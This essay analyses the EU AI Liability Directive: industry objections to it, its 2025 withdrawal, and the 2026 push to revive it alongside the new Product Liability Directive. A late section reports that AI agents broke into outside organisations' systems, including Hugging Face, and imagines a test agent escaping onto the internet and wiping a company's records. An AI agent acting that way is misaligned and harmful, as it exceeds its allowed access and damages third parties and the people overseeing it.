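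These laws close only part of the gap. Equality law doesn't help if the tool misread her degree, and it is aimed at the employer, who may know little about how the tool works. A GDPR claim requires a breach of data protection rules, and the GDPR doesn't protect a company that loses a contract because an AI system wrongly scored its bid. The Brussels think tank CEPS argues in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) that neither the new PLD nor national law deals satisfactorily with discriminatory hiring tools, defamation by generative AI or fatal errors by automated diagnosis systems. The diagnosis example is weak because the new PLD covers deaths caused by defective software, but the other two are better.

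The signatories also asked legislators to test the new PLD in practice before adding to it. This is sensible for injuries, because courts may well find the directive's presumptions sufficient. But waiting won't help the job applicant, because the directive's list of damage doesn't include her loss.

### Chatbots

DigitalEurope's phrase "software, including AI" makes the new PLD's coverage of chatbots sound clearer than it is. The directive covers software as a service but not services in general, and a chatbot could be either. The European Law Institute proposes asking who primarily uses the software. Under this test, software is a product if the provider makes it available as a tool for customers, but not if the provider uses it to deliver its own service. A companion chatbot for consumers would clearly be a product.

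A claimant whose chatbot turned out to be a service would have two other options:

- **Sue over the software behind the service.** In *Veedfald*, a case the EU Court of Justice decided in 2001, one hospital made a defective fluid, and another hospital run by the same municipality used it to treat a patient. The institute suggests that a company could similarly be liable as the manufacturer of software it developed for its own service. It is unclear whether this works when the software and the service are hard to separate.
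- **Sue over the app.** The app through which people reach the chatbot is certainly a product, and the chatbot might count as a "related service" and therefore as a component of it. The institute itself asks whether this is "too far-fetched".

Only the Court of Justice can settle these questions. The institute published its analysis in June 2026, almost a year and a half after the joint statement, so the associations were relying on coverage that was still uncertain.

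Classing a chatbot as a product doesn't by itself make its maker liable either. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case in San Francisco, the parents of a boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT coached him. The new PLD covers death, but in a similar case a European court would still have to decide whether the chatbot was defective and whether it caused the death, when the person's own decision came between its output and the death. The directive leaves some questions about causation to national law.

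The AILD would have helped only some people harmed by chatbots as well. It would not have covered people who act on an AI system's advice, so a user who lost her savings by following a chatbot's investment tip could have used neither directive. It would have been more useful to someone whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal, because there the output itself does the harm.

### The evidence for a legal gap

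DigitalEurope said in November 2024 that there were "no examples where extra legislation is needed". This is wrong as a description of the law, because the new PLD's list of damage does not include the job applicant's loss. It is more defensible as a claim about actual cases, because the Commission had not found a court case in which an injured person lost because the existing rules were inadequate for AI.

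BusinessEurope emphasised this in 2023, quoting the Commission's admission that there were no such cases. But the Commission explained in the same passage of its impact assessment that most of the AI systems in question were not yet on the market, so the lack of cases showed little about how courts would treat them. BusinessEurope's argument was stronger by the end of 2024, when far more people were using AI and there was still no obvious wave of failed claims in Europe.

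The European Commission responded to this too, arguing that proving a case against an opaque AI system can be so expensive and slow that people don't sue at all. Someone who gets a standard rejection email may not know that software assessed her application. This is plausible, but we'd expect few lawsuits both if AI rarely harms anyone and if its victims can't prove their cases. Complaints to equality bodies, or lawyers' records of the cases they turned down, would help to distinguish these two explanations. The Commission instead cited a public consultation that confirmed its concerns, but opinions about a problem are a poor measure of how often it occurs.

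Others thought the difficulty of proof was real. In *AI Liability*, a brief for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Kullas called the presumption of causality "appropriate" because AI systems are complex and opaque, though he doubted that the EU could base the law on its power to harmonise the single market. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave an opinion on the AILD that was "positive with reservations", according to the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

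In the January statement, MedTech Europe and its co-signatories say that the European Parliamentary Research Service's initial appraisal of the Commission's impact assessment "confirmed" the "absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". They cite no other source for this claim. Their footnote describes a narrower finding, that the impact assessment did not make clear how the AILD would interact with other laws, including the PLD. That is a fair criticism of the Commission's work and a reason to ask for a clearer explanation, but it doesn't show that the two laws cover the same harm.

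The signatories left out the research service's more recent study, which the legal affairs committee had requested and which had come out four months earlier. In that study, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, Hacker (2024) agreed that the Commission's impact assessment was flawed. He thought it had explored too few policy options and cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. Unlike the associations, he wanted a wider AILD, extended to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software. He also discussed combining fault-based with strict liability, and recommended turning the directive into a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state.

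Hacker was an outside author who had already criticised both 2022 proposals as "half-hearted", so his study was neither a neutral verdict nor the Parliament's position. Still, the joint statement would lead readers to think that the research service's work supported withdrawal, when its latest study recommended a broader law.

### Costs and contracts between businesses

The signatories predicted that the AILD would raise costs and discourage investment in AI, but gave no figure. The European Commission predicted the reverse, estimating that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market by making liability more predictable across borders. In a 2020 survey, liability was the most cited external obstacle among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, with 43% naming it.

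That estimate looks optimistic, because the AILD would have harmonised only some rules of proof, and countries could have kept rules that favoured claimants more. BusinessEurope had spotted this in 2023 and asked for identical rules everywhere. CEPS also wanted full harmonisation, but with much stricter liability than BusinessEurope would have accepted. It cited a 2020 estimate that new AI liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy. That figure includes wider benefits such as fewer accidents, so it isn't directly comparable with the Commission's. Still, the two differ by a factor of several hundred, so neither is very reliable. Dropping the AILD would leave in place the differences between national laws that had worried BusinessEurope.

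The most specific objection in the January statement was that the AILD would disrupt contracts between companies. Companies that buy and sell AI often agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. For example, a factory might buy an AI system for quality control under a contract that caps the developer's liability at €1 million. If the system failed and the factory lost €5 million, it might try to sue outside the contract for the other €4 million, because companies could claim under the AILD. It could use a disclosure order and the presumption of causality to support its claim.

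Whether this would work depends on national law and the contract. Some countries don't let a company avoid its contract in this way, and a well-drafted liability cap will usually apply to claims outside the contract too. The AILD created no new ground for suing and had no provision removing such caps. The risk was that better access to evidence would encourage more companies to try, which would be costly even if most of them lost.

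Businesses also have less freedom in negotiating these contracts than the signatories implied. CEPS warned that dominant developers could force customers to waive their right to recover money from them. A small company that uses a large developer's model may have to accept the terms it is offered and then pay for harm that began with the model. The cyclist and the job applicant never signed a contract with the developer, so protecting business contracts is no reason to deny them easier proof. Legislators could have dealt with the objection by adding a sentence that kept liability terms between businesses in force.

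## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it, 2025 to 2026

On 11 February 2025, thirteen days after twelve industry associations called for an end to the AILD, the Commission listed it among 37 proposals that it intended to withdraw within six months. The list is in the annexes to its 2025 work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025). The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason and promised to assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

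CCIA Europe welcomed the decision the next day in *Tech Welcomes Red Tape Cutting Efforts by EU Commission* (2025), which attributed the decision to "serious concerns" among industry, several member states and members of the European Parliament (MEPs). CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to go further, because by the association's count at least 14 of the 45 new initiatives planned for 2025 would affect the digital economy.

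Parliament was split. Axel Voss, who was preparing its position, called the decision a "strategic mistake", Kroet reported for Euronews in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*. Two weeks earlier, however, in the internal market committee's debate of 28 January, he had said he would consider dropping the directive if it created no value for businesses, consumers or member states, according to Agence Europe. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted that committee's opinion, already wanted to reject the text and see how the new PLD worked first.

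The committee sided with Złotowski in May 2025, calling the directive premature and unnecessary and asking the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's page on the directive. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* records that Voss's own group, the centre-right European People's Party, was among the opponents.

On 7 April, consumer and digital rights groups including BEUC, Article 19 and Mozilla asked the Commission for new AI liability rules, in a letter reported in Kroet's *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say*. They argued that some national laws might protect people harmed by AI well enough but others did not, so a person's chance of compensation would depend on the country.

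The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its legal affairs committee decided against doing so on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. MLex reported an "overwhelming" majority against a challenge in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

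The Commission did not have to withdraw the AILD. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the work programme, said that Parliament and the Council could persuade the Commission to keep a proposal if they promised to do extensive work on it. Five of the 37 proposals are missing from the October notice, including a 2008 equal-treatment directive that the Commission had described as blocked.

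### Doubts among governments

The best evidence for the Commission's official reason is an October 2024 Council document with comments from 14 of the 27 member states. It predates DigitalEurope's call to drop the directive by a few weeks and the joint industry statement by three months.

Some of these governments took positions similar to those of the associations. Denmark wanted the directive to cover only high-risk AI, partly to reduce the overlap with the PLD. Czechia found it hard to judge whether the rules were necessary when nobody had experience with such cases. BusinessEurope had made a similar argument in 2023.

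But Czechia was also worried about victims. Czech law already has strict liability for damage caused by vehicles, by objects and by the operation of a business, and Czechia feared that new fault-based rules for AI would overshadow these more generous rules. Belgium thought the directive did too little for victims, because they would still have had to prove most of the case. It asked why people harmed by lower-risk AI should get less protection. It also objected that the directive would not apply where a human acted on an AI system's advice, because companies could escape it by having an employee approve the output without checking it.

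Belgium concluded that a special regime for AI inside the PLD would have been more efficient. BusinessEurope had asked for the opposite, to keep as much AI as possible out of the PLD. A government's opposition to the AILD is therefore poor evidence that industry had persuaded it.

France was the most hostile member state. According to Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, it wrote that the proposal "does not seem justified" and might do more harm than good. Nannini isn't reliable on every detail. The paper says the internal market committee voted in May 2025 to continue work on the rules, when the committee had asked for their rejection. But Bertuzzi (2024), in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*, also describes France as the leader of the opposition. MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*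 reported that several states questioned what the directive would add at a technical meeting on 11 November.

The disclosure rules caused the most difficulty because they conflicted with national court procedure. Belgium has no procedure for a "potential claimant" to obtain evidence before suing. Czechia allows pre-trial disclosure only in competition cases, though a court can secure evidence that might otherwise disappear. Danish courts can take evidence before a lawsuit in certain circumstances.

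The Commission predicted "no foreseeable agreement" on the directive, but governments had discussed it only in a working party and had taken no official position. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing work on it. Šefčovič defended the withdrawals by saying that proposals were sometimes stuck for many years. However, the AILD was newer than most of the proposals on his list, and work on it had been on hold for much of the time pending the AI Act.

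### Simplification and the Paris speech

Because the governments had doubts about the directive, the Commission could drop it with little political damage, but those doubts don't explain why it did so in February 2025, seven months after updating the text.

The new Commission had made simpler rules for business one of its main aims. On the evening of the decision, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, had "strongly pushed" for the withdrawal, and that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was "not fully invested" in defending the directive. Nannini says McGrath defended it publicly that day. Both accounts may be true, since a commissioner can defend a proposal in public without fighting for it among colleagues.

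In an interview with the Financial Times that Friday, Virkkunen gave a different reason from the one in the work programme. She said the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, according to a news report reposted as Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. That would have been a reason to drop the directive even if the Council could have agreed on it. An official from the Commission's justice department stayed closer to the official line, telling the internal market committee on 18 February that the main cause was the difficulty of the file.

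The argument that US pressure led the Commission to withdraw the directive rests mostly on timing. On 11 February US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill AI innovation. That same day the Commission adopted the work programme listing the directive for withdrawal, though some coverage dates the decision to 12 February, when the Commission presented the programme to Parliament. It can hardly have drawn up a list of 37 withdrawals, with a reason for each, in response to a speech given that day.

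The Trump administration could have applied pressure earlier, and Virkkunen's denial doesn't settle the matter, because she would have denied it either way. But the written objections from France, Belgium and Czechia date from before the US election of November 2024. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone sensibly concluded in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the directive's prospects were already poor.

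### Evidence of lobbying

Voss said in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* that the explanation "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists" and that the Commission had "caved". He knew the file better than almost anyone in Parliament, but this was an inference for which he offered no documents, and the Commission had just withdrawn a proposal he was working on.

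In the debate of 28 January, one of his opponents, the German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn, said that she had met "many stakeholders" and that many of them wanted the proposal withdrawn because existing law covered every known case. Her remark is direct evidence that people who wanted the directive withdrawn had access to a legislator, and that she repeated their argument in committee. But she did not name them, and as a liberal who thought the directive "profoundly unnecessary" she may not have needed persuading.

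CCIA Europe's press release shows that the association got what it had asked for on the AILD, but also that the Commission was not simply following its requests. In the same annex, the Commission dropped a proposal on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that companies must use to meet a technical standard, and gave the same reason. CCIA Europe complained that dropping the proposal would keep outdated rules in place.

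LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, another group that investigates corporate lobbying, have studied lobbying on related EU rules more closely than lobbying on the AILD. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* uses lobbying papers and interviews with insiders to argue that large technology companies weakened the code of practice for advanced AI models. It mentions the AILD only in passing, as "an early casualty" of deregulation. In January 2026 the two groups compared companies' demands with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026). That method requires a new text to compare, and a withdrawal produces only a stated reason. The reason given for withdrawing the AILD was disagreement among legislators,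 which is not an argument against the directive on its merits.

BusinessEurope's hundreds of meetings with the Commission show that it had excellent access, but they cover every subject it lobbies on. A log entry for a meeting with Virkkunen's staff about the AILD, such as one in December 2024, would be better evidence of lobbying on the directive. Minutes or emails would be better still, because they could show what the association asked for and how officials replied. No such record is known to be public for any of the three associations. Even strong evidence of this kind would leave open whether the Commission would have dropped the directive anyway.

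On this evidence, the joint statement of January 2025 probably made little difference to the Commission, because it came late and the most important doubts were already in writing in the Council. Industry's complaints about overlapping rules are more likely to have had an effect, since they had gone on for more than two years and gave Virkkunen's simplification drive much of its vocabulary. In Parliament, the associations and the directive's opponents were making nearly identical arguments by early 2025, and a hostile committee made the forecast of no agreement more believable.

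### Twenty-seven national regimes

Supporters of the directive also argued that dropping it was bad for business. Voss warned that without common rules, liability for harm done by AI would fall under a "fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems", which would suffocate European start-ups. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky likewise wrote in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025) that companies could not know which of the 27 legal frameworks they would face.

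BusinessEurope had given much the same warning in 2023, and the withdrawal left its members with the problem it had described.

IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported Virkkunen's reply that the directive itself would have produced fragmented rules. She had a point, since the directive set only a minimum. Suppose a small company makes warehouse robots and sells them in Belgium and Czechia. Under Belgian law, breaking almost any legal rule counts as fault if it causes damage, even if the rule was not meant to protect the victim. A Czech victim may be able to use strict liability instead. The directive would have left both differences in place, and the company would have needed a lawyer in each country with or without it.

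The directive would have given the company a common minimum for disclosure and for one presumption. Frattone therefore thought the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses. The lawyer Peter Craddock doubted that the national differences mattered much, and told the IAPP that they do not usually lead to "massive differences in terms of outcome".

Nannini disagrees, citing a 2020 study for Parliament which found that differing liability rules lead companies to develop different products for different countries. He adds that fragmentation favours large companies from outside Europe, which can afford the legal advice. If so, fragmentation hurts CCIA Europe's biggest members less than it hurts the smaller companies that BusinessEurope's national federations represent. This may partly explain why CCIA Europe called for withdrawal and BusinessEurope, as far as is known, did not.

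The fragmentation argument supports a different law, a regulation with identical rules in every country. Such a regulation would have met the objections of both Virkkunen and BusinessEurope, but it would have interfered far more with national law, which was what the governments disliked about the directive.

### The calls for new rules in 2026

AI liability came up again in Parliament in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' computer systems. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over such break-ins, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

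At a summit in Dublin in mid-October, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to handle the risks from autonomous agents (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Brando Benifei, a Socialist MEP who helped negotiate the law, replied that its fines can punish a company without compensating anybody.

MEPs also pressed for the directive's revival in a written question to the Commission, E-10-2026-003743. The dispute came up again on 22 October in a plenary debate on global AI governance. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). He added that the AI Act and the new PLD already covered some aspects of liability. His account matches the reason given in February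 2025, but not Virkkunen's comments that week about cutting bureaucracy.

The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about the withdrawal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Arba Kokalari, from the Swedish centre-right, said the Socialists and Greens were living on "a completely different planet" and that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

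The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison is a weak argument for an AI liability law, because the new PLD will treat the developer of a defective AI product much like the maker of the charger.

The break-ins make a better case, though not for the old directive. Suppose an agent that a developer is testing gets onto the internet and wipes a small company's customer records. The company can't use the new PLD, which only lets individuals claim. The developer could also argue that it had not yet put the agent on the market. The company could have sued under the AILD, but it would have had to prove that the developer was at fault, for instance because it set up the test carelessly. It could have used Article 3 to obtain the developer's records only if the agent counted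 as high-risk, which depends mainly on what a system is for, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. A general-purpose agent might well not have qualified.

Van Sparrentak seems to have recognised this, since the new liability law she asked for would be wider and would already apply while companies are developing and testing their AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe and BusinessEurope are not known to have taken a public position on the revival in 2026.

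Supporters would need the Commission to make a new proposal, because Parliament can ask for a law but cannot introduce one. They would also need votes from the centre-right, whose opposition helped defeat the court challenge in December 2025.

### The new PLD in national law

On 5 December 2026, member states still had four days to write the new PLD into national law, so it was too early to say how many would miss the deadline.

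The new directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December, but a person generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company. If an app injures someone in a country that is late in changing its law, the victim has to rely on the old national rules, which a court must read in line with the directive as far as it can. Whether the app counts as a product could then be as unclear as it was in 1985.

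ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It compares this with the American bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. The AILD might have helped such a customer prove fault, if national law allowed a claim for the loss.

Countries may also differ on the development-risk defence for undiscoverable defects. Under the 1985 PLD, Finland and Luxembourg denied the defence for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products made from the human body. Of these exclusions, only Finland's and Luxembourg's cover ordinary software, and both countries must notify the Commission by 9 December to keep them. If Finland keeps its exclusion, the developer of an AI system with an undiscoverable flaw could be liable there but not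 in Sweden.
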